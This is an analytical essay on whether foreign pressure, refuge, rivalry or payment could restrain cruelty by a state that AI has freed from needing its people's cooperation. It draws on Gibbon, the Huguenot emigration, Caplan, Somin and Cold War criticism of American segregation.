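# Whether outside powers could restrain cruelty inside a self-sufficient, AI-empowered state or bloc

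## What could restrain a ruler from outside

An external check is anything that another state or foreign actor can do, or threaten to do, that makes a ruler treat those under his power less cruelly. A trade embargo, an invasion, an open border or a large sum of money can each be a check. Internal cruelty means killing, torture, enslavement or severe repression of beings under a state's control. The definition uses "beings" rather than "citizens" so that it can include AI systems. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a research profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that advanced AI systems will deserve moral consideration and that an oppressive state will exploit them anyway.

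The nearest restraint on a ruler has usually come from inside the country. He needs soldiers to fire, clerks to keep the lists and workers to pay for both, and any of them can refuse, desert or strike. AI might free him from that need. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that present autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. Those people often have limits, but an autocracy that ran on AI would not be bound by them. In their place, he writes, swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. Propaganda that adapts to one person over years could keep most of the rest loyal. The worry extends to democracies, whose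 safeguards against using the army on their own citizens are easier to get round when the tools need only a few operators.

This is a forecast, since no government yet polices a country without police officers. An AI built to refuse cruel orders would restore some of the old restraint, but a cruel ruler is very unlikely to ask for one. If the forecast is right, most of the remaining restraint will be whatever foreigners can impose.

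Outside powers have a mixed record of restraining cruel regimes. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have brought totalitarian regimes down: external competition, resistance at home and trouble over the succession. AI could weaken resistance by exposing it early, and it could ease the succession, because an AI ordered to preserve a regime does not die. Foreign armies did defeat Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. But 80,000 Hours explains that such regimes meet violent opposition because they threaten the rest of the world. On that account, the victors were mainly protecting themselves, and the people inside benefited as a result. In the Soviet Union and China, conditions improved after a ruler died, not after a foreign ultimatum. The economist Bryan Caplan recalled in a 2005 Econlib post that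 internal killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin's death and that the Chinese could resume fairly normal lives after Mao's.

### Terms

A self-sufficient state can keep its economy, armed forces and AI running without foreign goods, labour or goodwill. A hegemon is a state so strong that all the others together cannot resist it. A country can be one without being the other. A closed country could meet its needs from its own mines and data centres and still be easy to conquer. A hegemon might need foreign medicines, though it could probably take them by force if nobody would sell them. A bloc is a group of states that pool military, economic or AI power and act together towards outsiders. It may reach self-sufficiency or hegemony even when no member could do so alone.

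In a balance of power, several states are strong enough that none can dominate the rest. Mutual deterrence is peace that holds because each side could inflict unacceptable harm on the other even after being attacked. A country with a few dozen well-hidden missiles can deter a much stronger one without matching it in any other respect. Both arrangements discourage conquest, but they do nothing directly to protect people from their own ruler. They can also make rescue harder, because the same weapons deter foreign forces that would intervene to free those people.

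Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom had in mind an AI far beyond human ability, but the term also fits a state that controls one. How large the advantages must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

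Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, debated whether the United States could have gained control of the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have done so by striking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The dispute can't be settled, but it is a reason not to treat a lead in a single weapon as decisive. AI may differ from the bomb because each generation of AI can help design the next, and Amodei fears that the leader's advantage could therefore compound until nobody can catch up.

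### Six routes

Outsiders can try to act on a ruler in roughly six ways.

- Armed intervention: foreign forces remove the ruler or occupy the place where the cruelty happens.
- Refusal to supply: a state or a company stops selling the ruler something he relies on. The hold lasts until he can make it, steal it or buy it elsewhere.
- Refuge: another country lets in those who flee. This helps everyone who gets out, but it restrains the ruler only if he minds losing them, and a ruler whose factories run without workers may be glad to see them go.
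- The example of a better-run rival: people in the cruel state, officials included, see that others live better and begin to doubt their own system.
- Competition for the allegiance of third countries: two powers court the same undecided governments, and a reputation for cruelty at home costs one of them votes, bases or contracts.
- Payment: outsiders buy better treatment with money, technology or concessions. Where the parties hold different values and each gives up something so that both think the result better, philosophers call the exchange moral trade. A ruler who earns money by stopping does, unfortunately, acquire a reason to start again.

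### Four tests

Outside pressure can restrain a ruler's cruelty only under four conditions. Outsiders must have the means to act, and they must be willing to accept the losses that acting brings them. The ruler must stand to lose something he needs or, if outsiders offer payment, to gain something he wants. The pressure must also be tied to how he treats people at home, because a ruler who can satisfy foreigners by recalling a fleet will do that instead.

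In an invented country, Varn, the ruler works a minority to death in mines guarded by drones. The drones need an alloy that only two foreign countries refine. Varn has eighteen months' stock, and its own refinery is three years from completion.

The two suppliers have the means to cut off Varn's alloy, since it can't buy the alloy anywhere else, but they are not equally willing. One government is appalled by the mines and sells little to Varn anyway. The other earns 4% of its export income there and joins the embargo only after Varn's navy begins to harass its fishing boats. The ruler needs the shipments only until his refinery opens, but without them his drones will start to fail in eighteen months. The two governments jointly demand only that the navy leave the fishing grounds, so when the ruler withdraws his ships, the shipments resume and the mines stay open.

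Varn's suppliers had the means, the will and enough leverage over the ruler, but the miners gained nothing. The fishing boats gave the reluctant supplier a reason to act, and it then acted over the boats instead of the miners. Something similar probably happens often, because foreigners are most willing to accept losses to put pressure on a ruler when they are in danger themselves, and they then bargain over that danger.

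Once the refinery opens, the state is self-sufficient, so the ruler could ignore the suppliers if they demanded that the mines close. Under hegemony, the suppliers would be unable to withhold the alloy even if he still needed it, because they could not defend themselves if he chose to take it.

### Three positions

Some writers expect several powers to restrain one another's cruelty, even unintentionally. In an Econlib post written while he was preparing the chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. A regime that wants to last needs successors who believe in it, but while freer states exist, it must expose those future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals, and the exposure weakens their belief. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that when there are several governments,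 people harmed by one can "vote with their feet", which nobody could do under a world government. Caplan's mechanism relies on people having to learn from abroad. If AI does a state's research, the ruler might keep up with his rivals without exposing his successors to the outside world, and it is unclear how much of the dilemma would remain.

A gloomier view is that several powers would leave one another alone. Amodei warns that even rivals who cannot overpower each other could each repress their own populations, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and that those populations would have no powerful AI to resist with. States have good reasons not to interfere, since interference between equals is dangerous and a government that criticises its neighbour's prisons invites questions about its own. The disagreement with Caplan is partly over motive. The outside influences Caplan describes weaken a regime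 whether or not anyone abroad cares about its victims, whereas most of the six routes work only if somebody abroad cares, or at least sees an advantage in acting as if they did.

The remaining position concerns a single dominant power, and writers disagree about it. 80,000 Hours observes that pressure from other states has been one of the main things that defeated totalitarianism, and that a global totalitarian government would face none. Caplan ends his post with the same fear: "Politically, the great danger is movement in the direction of world government." But Amodei argues that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, if it became predominant in AI, could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. His company, Anthropic, has urged tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to advanced chips and action against their copying of American models, so that democracies hold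 a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with those labs and would gain commercially from both measures, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

These two lessons are compatible, because a dominant coalition could be the best protection available to people in other countries while leaving its own people with no outside protection. Which lesson matters more depends on how likely the coalition is to turn cruel. Amodei does not treat that risk as negligible, and in the same essay he calls for hard limits on what democracies do with AI at home.

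### Where AI power lies in late 2026

Two countries lead in AI, and neither is a hegemon. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the field bipolar.

American AI models lead Chinese ones by a matter of months. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the gap at six to nine months in November 2026. The gap looks smaller when measured by performance scores. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at about 3% in October.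 The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. On some tasks, the difference in score is also large. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

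Computing power is much less evenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Freedom Frequency puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. Parrack adds that this advantage may matter more than a few months' lead in research, because with models of equal quality the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. American companies also have much larger spending plans. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

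Parrack warns that China could close much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model or its algorithms, or by distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, although Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. For internal cruelty, the ratio may be the wrong thing to watch. Watching and policing a population could well take far less computing power than overtaking a rival, so a state might stop needing its people while it was still behind its rival.

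Other countries have much less leverage. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all want a strong position in some part of the industry, but Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Private companies may have more leverage than most of these governments, and Segal notes that they could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit that threat. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these were only about four months behind the best closed models. A government with enough chips can therefore use nearly current AI on its own population without a foreign company's permission, and very few governments could deny it the chips.

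## Rome and divided Europe: refuge from a tyrant

Edward Gibbon argued in 1776, in the first volume of his history of Rome's decline, that rival states protect people from their own rulers. In the chapter *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, he wrote that the victims of Rome's worst emperors were more wretched than the victims of tyranny in any other age or country, both because they still held the ideas of their freeborn ancestors and because they could not escape.

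An emperor could exile a man who displeased him to a barren island or the frozen banks of the Danube. To escape, the man had to cross a vast stretch of land and sea without anyone recognising him. Beyond the frontier he would find the ocean, deserts, tribes whose language he did not speak, and dependent kings who would gladly hand him back to win the emperor's protection. Gibbon writes that the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. He overstates this a little, since Parthia, a large and organised empire, lay on Rome's eastern border throughout the reigns he has in mind. But no neighbour was strong enough to make Rome treat its subjects differently.

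Gibbon then imagines a modern European tyrant who meets no resistance "either in his own breast, or in his people". He closely resembles the ruler Amodei fears, whom AI has freed from the need for willing soldiers and clerks. Gibbon expected such a man still to feel "a gentle restraint" from abroad, through the example of other kings, the dread of censure, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. His victim could escape across a nearby border and find safety, a new fortune "adequate to his merit", freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge.

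### How the restraint was supposed to work

Example and censure both depend on shame. A king dislikes seeing his equals govern more mildly, or hearing what they think of him. Gibbon adds that Europe's states resembled one another in religion, language and manners. Shame probably needs that resemblance, because a ruler who despises his neighbours' standards won't be ashamed of failing to meet them. He heeds his allies' advice only while he needs allies. Fear of enemies presumably restrains him because a king whose subjects hate him is easier to invade.

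A refugee can hurt the ruler he fled by working and paying taxes elsewhere, by turning foreign opinion against the ruler with his complaints, or by joining a hostile army. Gibbon's refugee, whose merit will earn him a fortune in a strange country, is an officer, a writer or a skilled craftsman. A serf with a bad master had much less to offer a foreign king.

Gibbon's *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* credits Europe's milder government to "the mutual influence of fear and shame", and his own footnotes contain one small piece of evidence about shame. The first edition remarked that men like Arcadius and Honorius, two feeble late emperors, might again be slumbering on the thrones of the House of Bourbon. Louis XVI, who read English books, took this as a description of himself and told a prince that he resented it. So a king did care what a foreign historian wrote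 about him. Later editions changed the phrase to "the thrones of the South", but nobody recorded any other change.

The same essay contains an argument that doesn't rely on shame. Under Rome, the happiness of a hundred million people depended on the merit of one or two rulers, who might be children. Gibbon's Europe had twelve kingdoms, three sizeable republics and many smaller states, so a capable ruler could reign in one while a fool reigned in another. Suppose any ruler has a one in five chance of being cruel, and fifteen states with equal populations get their rulers independently. On average, a fifth of the people will live under a cruel ruler. This is the same average as in a single world empire over many reigns, so division alone doesn't lower it. But with fifteen states, there is about a 96% chance that at least one has a cruel ruler, and almost no chance that they all do at once.

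Rome's record fits this fairly well. Gibbon counts about eighty years of almost unbroken tyranny before Domitian's death in 96, and calls the period from then until Commodus's accession in 180 the happiest in human history. Conditions improved because the emperors were better men, not because foreign powers had become more able to restrain them. Gibbon thought these emperors must often have reflected that their successors might be worse.

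Immanuel Kant objected to a single world power on other grounds. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on lasting peace, he accepts that separate states live in a condition of war, but still prefers them to a "universal monarchy" because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". A world government would therefore become a "soulless despotism", stifle what is good and then collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted rival powers to maintain peace by balancing and competing with one another, rather than a despotism to impose it by weakening everyone. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the passage as a warning about a world state imposed by force, which does not rule out one that states join freely.

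AI could undermine Kant's reasoning. Laws weaken with distance when a ruler must rely on distant officials, who may be lazy, corrupt or merciful. If AI systems carried out the same order with equal vigour in every province, a world empire could remain despotic without tending to collapse.

### The Huguenots after 1685

The flight of the Huguenots, France's Calvinist Protestants, is a good test of Gibbon's claim because they had several foreign refuges within reach. The Edict of Nantes had guaranteed their religious freedom since 1598. *Background of the Huguenot Migration* explains that Louis XIV came to see two faiths in one country as an obstacle to absolute rule. In the early 1680s he had soldiers lodge in Protestant homes until the families converted, and in October 1685 he revoked the edict.

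He also forbade Protestants to leave. According to Hornung's *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014), the king had assumed that only debtors and people without property or special skills would want to go. Those who tried risked life imprisonment, deportation into slavery or death, and about 200,000 fled anyway. *Background of the Huguenot Migration* puts the number at 150,000 to 200,000 out of roughly 900,000, about one in five.

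Most went to England, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the German states. The best records are from Brandenburg-Prussia, whose ruler, Frederick William, shared the refugees' Calvinist faith. Three weeks after the revocation, he issued an edict inviting them in. His delegates met them in Amsterdam and Frankfurt and arranged their passage. They received abandoned houses, loans for workshops and a fifteen-year exemption from nearly all taxes. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came to a country of about 1.5 million people. By the early eighteenth century, they made up as much as a fifth of Berlin's population.

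Frederick William was moved by sympathy, but he also wanted taxpayers, soldiers and craftsmen to fill the towns that war and plague had emptied. In February 1686, only four months after the revocation, he began to turn away unskilled Huguenots. Gibbon's phrase about a fortune adequate to the refugee's merit was accurate, since admission came to depend on skill.

Prussia gained a good deal in the long run. Hornung matched immigration lists from 1700 with the accounts of 750 textile manufactories in 1802 and found higher productivity in towns where more Huguenots had settled. Thriving towns might have attracted more refugees. To account for this, he used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War to predict how many it received, since the Prussian government had sent refugees to depopulated towns, and the result held. In the short run, though, many of the subsidised workshops failed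 because they made luxuries that few Prussians could afford.

Prussia's gain does not measure France's loss, which is hard to establish. *France's Economic Wound* (Diebolt and Huesler 2025) claims to give the first economy-wide estimate of the long-run cost. An article in LSE Business Review says the overall effect on the French areas that lost many people is unclear, although the departures may have slowed the spread of skills there. If an estimate took 340 years to appear, Louis probably saw no clear signal to change course.

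The fifth of French Protestants who left escaped persecution once they crossed the border, but it continued for the rest, who recovered a lawful civil status only in 1787, a century after the revocation. Louis evidently minded losing them, since he threatened them with slavery for leaving. He guarded the frontier to keep his weavers, though he could have kept them by letting them worship in peace.

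Foreign governments sometimes asked Louis to treat the remaining Protestants better, and once they won a small concession. In 1713, as Britain and France made peace, Queen Anne obtained the release of more than a hundred Protestants whom he had condemned to row in his galleys, but Protestant worship stayed illegal. Neighbouring states were able to shelter refugees, and willing to when the refugees were useful. Louis lost subjects he wanted to keep, but apparently none he needed, and nobody made ending the persecution a condition of anything he badly wanted.

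### Growth, collapse and slavery

Most research on Europe's division has tried to explain why Europe grew rich rather than why its rulers might have been less cruel. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern prosperity owes a great deal to the failure of any later empire to replace the Roman one. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) ask why China kept reuniting and Europe did not. China faced one severe threat, from the horsemen of the northern steppe, which small states could not meet alone. Europe faced lesser threats from several directions, which local rulers handled better than a distant emperor could. Each additional nomad attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability that China was united. A single authority ruled China for a total of 1,008 years between AD 0 and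 1800, while Europe had 114 independent states by 1300.

Some of their findings are hard to reconcile with Gibbon's argument. Taxes were higher in divided Europe than in united China, and in peacetime China's population grew faster. If subjects could easily have moved to a gentler king, competition should have held European taxes down, but the rival states had to pay for defence against one another. But China suffered far more when order broke down, while Europe, with its many governments, was less likely to lose all of them at once. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, against two in Europe, although all such figures are rough. Disease and hunger, not soldiers, killed most of these people.

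Taxes and war deaths don't measure internal cruelty. A state can torture people it taxes lightly, and a famine after an invasion differs in kind from a purge. The evidence that division protected dissenters is mostly about prominent people. Ko and colleagues quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr's remark that many of Europe's most influential thinkers took advantage of its competing states. This supports Gibbon's picture of the talented refugee, but it is little evidence that division protected ordinary people.

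Slavery is much stronger evidence against Gibbon. Portugal, Spain, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Denmark were rivals with similar manners and, broadly, a common religion, as his argument requires. Their ships took part in a trade that carried more than twelve million Africans into Atlantic slavery. No king seems to have felt much shame before other kings who were doing the same thing. Competition could even make matters worse, because a government that gave up slave-grown sugar would have left the profits to its enemies. The settlement of 1713 that freed the French galley slaves also gave Britain the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America.

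Rivalry between states occasionally gave enslaved people a refuge. From 1693 Spain offered freedom in Florida to those who escaped from the English colony of Carolina and became Catholics. The offer weakened Carolina, and Spain continued to hold slaves elsewhere.

Gibbon does not count such people among those whom Europe's division protected. He calls "the savage nations of the globe" the common enemies of civilised society, and he lists the American colonies among Europe's strengths. Shame could restrain a king only when neighbouring courts cared enough about his victims to shame him. AI systems could go unprotected for the same reason, if they turn out to deserve moral consideration. If every leading state profits from mistreating them, none will have much reason to complain about the others.

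### Caplan on successors and Somin on exit

Caplan's argument about totalitarian succession is a modern form of Gibbon's restraint by example, except that the comparison with other countries influences the official who will one day replace the tyrant instead of the tyrant himself. Caplan makes the full argument in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

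Caplan observes that communist rule was most secure when it performed worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions and died in office. The regimes softened when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan thinks these leaders changed mainly because neighboring countries were freer and visibly richer and happier. Censorship hid much of this from ordinary people, but senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves, and they lost faith in the system.

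A regime can try to prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. Caplan writes that its future leaders would then be safer from foreign ideas for a few generations. But totalitarian states already have trouble learning, and without ideas to borrow they progress very slowly. Eventually their neighbours are far enough ahead to remove the regime at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would not face this difficulty, because its officials would have nothing better to compare their system with and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. A handful of totalitarian states with no free ones among them, as in Orwell's novel, would be nearly as secure. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, and he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008).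 His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his case depends on the number of independent states.

The evidence for that claim is thin. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one data point, and the role of foreign example in it is open to dispute. A reply in an Econlib discussion of Orwell calls growing knowledge of the West "a minor factor" compared with Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin's crimes and his readmission of former prisoners to the Party. On that reading, the loss of confidence came mostly from domestic events.

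The argument also applies only weakly to ordinary dictatorships. Caplan notes that many authoritarian governments give their people reasonable prosperity, so contact with foreigners is only mildly demoralising and the state can safely allow it. A rich, open country could keep up with its rivals and remain repressive.

Foreign rivals may even make a ruler harsher. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, pointed out that despots use outside enemies to justify extraordinary powers, and that a world government would remove that excuse. This is true but incomplete, because regimes have rarely had trouble finding enemies at home to use as the same excuse.

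Somin is concerned with people who want to leave. He argues, as he also does in Somin (2017), *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, that "foot voting" lets migrants choose which government to live under, whereas a single ballot almost never decides an election. States that can lose workers and investment also have a reason to govern better, which may benefit people who never move. A world government would remove both the choice and the pressure to govern well. Somin concedes that it might open the borders between its provinces, but he notes that many governments restrict movement even inside their own territory.

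Somin worries partly that the risk of tyranny grows over time. He writes that a democratic world government with a 1% chance of turning into a dictatorship each year would have a 37% chance of doing so within a century. That figure, which appears in both the 2017 essay and the later Cato Institute version, is actually the chance that the democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The chance that it falls is about 63%, so his assumption supports his case better than he realised. Real risks are unlikely to hold steady at 1%, but any risk that never goes away adds up, and under a world government there would be no other country from which to repair the damage.

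### A ruler who can spare his people

Louis XIV lost weavers, hatters and soldiers, some of whom joined the Prussian army. A ruler whose machines weave and fight would lose no production or military strength when people left. Foot voting restrains rulers mostly through the threat of departure, and that threat would no longer work. Leaving might also become easier, because a government with no use for a minority could find it cheaper to send them to the border by train than to guard them, and for those people exile is much better than a camp.

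Refugees would still need somewhere to go. Frederick William turned away people without useful skills, and if AI does most skilled work everywhere, hosts will see nearly all refugees as he saw unskilled Huguenots. The remaining motives for admitting them would be sympathy, such as his for fellow Calvinists, and a wish to embarrass the rival country they fled. Both can be strong, but a host that pays to support people whose work it doesn't need will probably admit fewer of them.

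Some rulers will want to stop people from leaving even if they don't need their work, because refugees talk and a few know secrets useful to foreign intelligence services. Seventeenth-century France could not seal its borders even with the threat of death, but surveillance of the sort Amodei describes might identify a family planning to leave before it had packed. The Roman Empire was a prison in Gibbon's account because it filled the known world and client kings returned fugitives. A state that can watch its whole frontier does not need either condition, and its people could be as trapped as Nero's senators even with free countries a few miles away.

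Caplan's dilemma would also weaken if AI did a closed regime's research. The regime would not have to match the leading powers, only be strong enough to make conquest too dangerous. Caplan thought better surveillance alone would do little, because the danger to the regime comes from hidden sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans and genetic tests that could identify them, or medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely. An AI that had read every official's correspondence since childhood could perhaps identify some of these sceptics with less scientific progress.

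Caplan discusses AI only in a footnote to his chapter. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a country or bloc might use a breakthrough in something like AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep the breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If he is right, several states are likely to survive, which by his own numbers is the best protection against a global tyranny. But the same leaks would also help a hermit state. A regime that can download a nearly current model gets the benefit of foreign science without sending students abroad. A model trained on the world's writing may also bring in foreign ideas, though, and the regime would have to filter them out without making the model much less useful.

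Dividing people among many rulers would still spread the risk of tyranny, even if no ruler needed his people. But it would not help those who lived under a cruel ruler and could not leave. For them, the only restraints left on Gibbon's list would be the censure of other states and the ruler's fear of enemies. Censure can work even if the victims cannot escape and their labour isn't worth anything, but the ruler has to want something from the people watching, as American governments did when the Soviet Union publicised segregation to countries whose support both powers wanted.

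## American segregation during the Cold War: a rival's criticism as pressure

After the Second World War, southern American states still separated Black and white people by law in schools, trains and restaurants. Poll taxes and threats kept most Black southerners from voting, and white mobs who killed Black people usually escaped punishment. The federal government had tolerated this for about half a century. From the late 1940s its lawyers began to argue against segregation before the Supreme Court, and one reason they gave was that the Soviet Union was using it to turn other countries against the United States. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, the legal historian Dudziak (1988) traced that reason through State Department files. Her research is probably the best historical evidence that rivalry between great powers can lead one of them to treat its own people less harshly.

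### From a Georgia lynching to the Supreme Court

On 25 July 1946, a mob in Monroe, Georgia, killed four Black people after one of them fought with a white man. A month later, the American embassy in Moscow sent Washington a translation of an editorial about such killings from *Trud*, a Soviet newspaper. The editors had taken their facts from the American press, which made them hard to deny. Embassy staff warned in November that the Soviet Union might press the subject harder, and in 1949 they called it one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. One official thought this had nothing to do with a wish to help Black Americans. He was probably right, but a reader in Bombay didn't need to trust Moscow's motives to be angry about a lynching. An outside power's willingness to impose an embargo or invade is usually in doubt, but the Soviet Union's willingness to criticize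 never was, because criticism required almost no sacrifice.

Readers outside the Soviet bloc were learning about American segregation anyway. In December 1946, the *Fiji Times & Herald* described Black Americans as one of the most persecuted minorities in the world. The American consul in Bombay reported "intense interest" in the colour question a few months before India became independent. In 1949, a columnist in newly independent Ceylon wrote that segregation in Washington was the best possible propaganda gift to the Kremlin as it courted the world's non-white peoples. A Shanghai newspaper argued that bombs and dollars might let the United States dominate the world for a while, but that it would also need moral superiority to lead.

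Some foreigners had experienced segregation themselves. In November 1947, a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to lodge Haiti's agriculture minister with the other guests at a conference. He left without attending, and the Haitian ambassador told the State Department that his government might refuse all invitations to states where its delegates would face such insults. A few weeks earlier, the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, had petitioned the United Nations about racial discrimination. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, which the UN Commission on Human Rights rejected in December. Walter White, the NAACP's leader, noticed that Britain, South Africa and the Soviet Union all welcomed the petition but feared that a UN inquiry would set a precedent for inquiries into their own conduct.

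State Department officials first tried to improve the country's image by placing articles in foreign newspapers and sponsoring Black speakers abroad. In July 1952 the activist Max Yergan told an audience in Lagos that the United States was moving towards full civil rights and that communism was a sinister force. The *West African Pilot* replied that Africans had heard similar warnings about Nazism, and that two world wars had done little to change their own position.

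Officials also wanted the practices themselves to change. In May 1946 Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, wrote that his department often found it "next to impossible" to answer foreign critics. Congress would not pass civil rights laws, so the Justice Department turned to the courts. Its lawyers quoted Acheson's letter in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), a case about agreements not to sell houses to Black buyers, and again in *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a case about segregated railway dining cars, adding extracts from Soviet magazines in the second. The Black litigants won both cases, and two more against universities in 1950, but the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether segregation was unconstitutional in itself.

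It had to face that question in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a case about segregated public schools. The Justice Department's lawyers filed a brief in December 1952 that gave almost two pages to a new letter from Acheson, by then secretary of state. He wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown steadily for six years, and that hostility was rising "in alarming proportions" among normally friendly peoples. "Racial discrimination furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills," the lawyers added. On 17 May 1954, the Court ruled that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. Within an hour, Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, had broadcast the news to eastern Europe. A weekly in French West Africa greeted the decision with "At last!", though its writer expected desperate struggles in some states.

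### How much of the change came from abroad

Dudziak's evidence concerns the president's administration, and she treats foreign policy as one critical motive among several. She does not claim that Soviet propaganda decided *Brown*, and she makes no argument about how the justices reached their votes. Their opinion doesn't mention communism.

The Court had begun to weaken segregation before the Cold War. In 1938 it ruled that Missouri could not deny a Black applicant a legal education equal to the one it offered white students, and in 1944 it struck down the Texas primary elections that excluded Black voters. NAACP lawyers argued both cases, the first when the Soviet Union was a distant concern and the second when it was an ally.

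Black voters also put pressure on the government. During the 1940s, well over a million Black southerners moved to northern and western cities. They had found the kind of refuge Gibbon described, but within the same country, so they could vote against the government that had failed them. In November 1947 Clark Clifford, an adviser to President Truman, wrote that the Black vote would be important in the 1948 election and that Truman should go as far as he could on minority rights. During that campaign, Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate, after the union leader A. Philip Randolph had called for civil disobedience against the segregated army. The order can easily be explained without Soviet criticism, although the Cold War strengthened Randolph's threat because the army needed recruits.

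Historians also disagree about who wanted the briefs. Barton Bernstein thought that a few government lawyers had pushed for them and the administration went along. Dudziak answers that the attorney general signed the first one, which was unusual, and that Truman boasted of it to a Harlem audience. The boast fits the electoral explanation at least as well as hers. The diplomatic correspondence is harder to explain as an appeal to voters, who would not have read it. The State Department's alarm was evidently real and gave the administration a reason to file briefs, but it could do so only because Black families and their lawyers had already brought the lawsuits.

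Foreign opinion also had limited power to determine what happened next. The State Department needed a ruling it could broadcast, but a ruling alone did not integrate schools. The government's brief in *Brown* recommended that lower courts arrange an "orderly and expeditious transition". In 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, before nine Black students could attend a white high school. Dudziak (1997), in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs*, concluded that the token desegregation there was enough for foreign policy, which required only an image of constitutional equality. In a 2004 article, Dudziak similarly argued that the formal legal change in *Brown* helped the American image whether or not schools desegregated.

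In the school year that began in 1963, little more than 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The proportion rose quickly only after 1964, when mass protest pushed Congress to let officials withhold federal money from segregated schools. The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in 1980 that the *Brown* ruling was possible because white and Black interests briefly coincided. Dudziak concludes from Bell's theory that the government may have had less reason to enforce the ruling once it had satisfied the foreign-policy interest.

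### Rivalry as an excuse for repression

In March 1947, Truman told Congress that nearly every nation must choose between freedom and oppression. Nine days later, he ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. Suspicion soon fell on people who criticised segregation too forcefully or alongside suspected communists. In 1951, William Patterson of the left-wing Civil Rights Congress gave the UN a petition that accused the American government of genocide. It documented 153 killings and 344 other violent crimes against Black people since 1945. The American embassy in Paris asked Patterson to surrender his passport, and officials seized it when he came home. The State Department said that letting him travel further would not be in the country's best interest.

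Other campaigners protected themselves by joining the fight against communism. The NAACP's 1950 convention told its directors to expel any branch that came under communist control. Segregationists linked desegregation itself to communism. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia, claimed that only communists stood to gain from *Brown*, and asked, "Who cares what Pravda prints?" A white Baptist pastor who opposed segregation told a Canadian journalist that people called anyone like him a communist, and that this was an effective way to shut him up.

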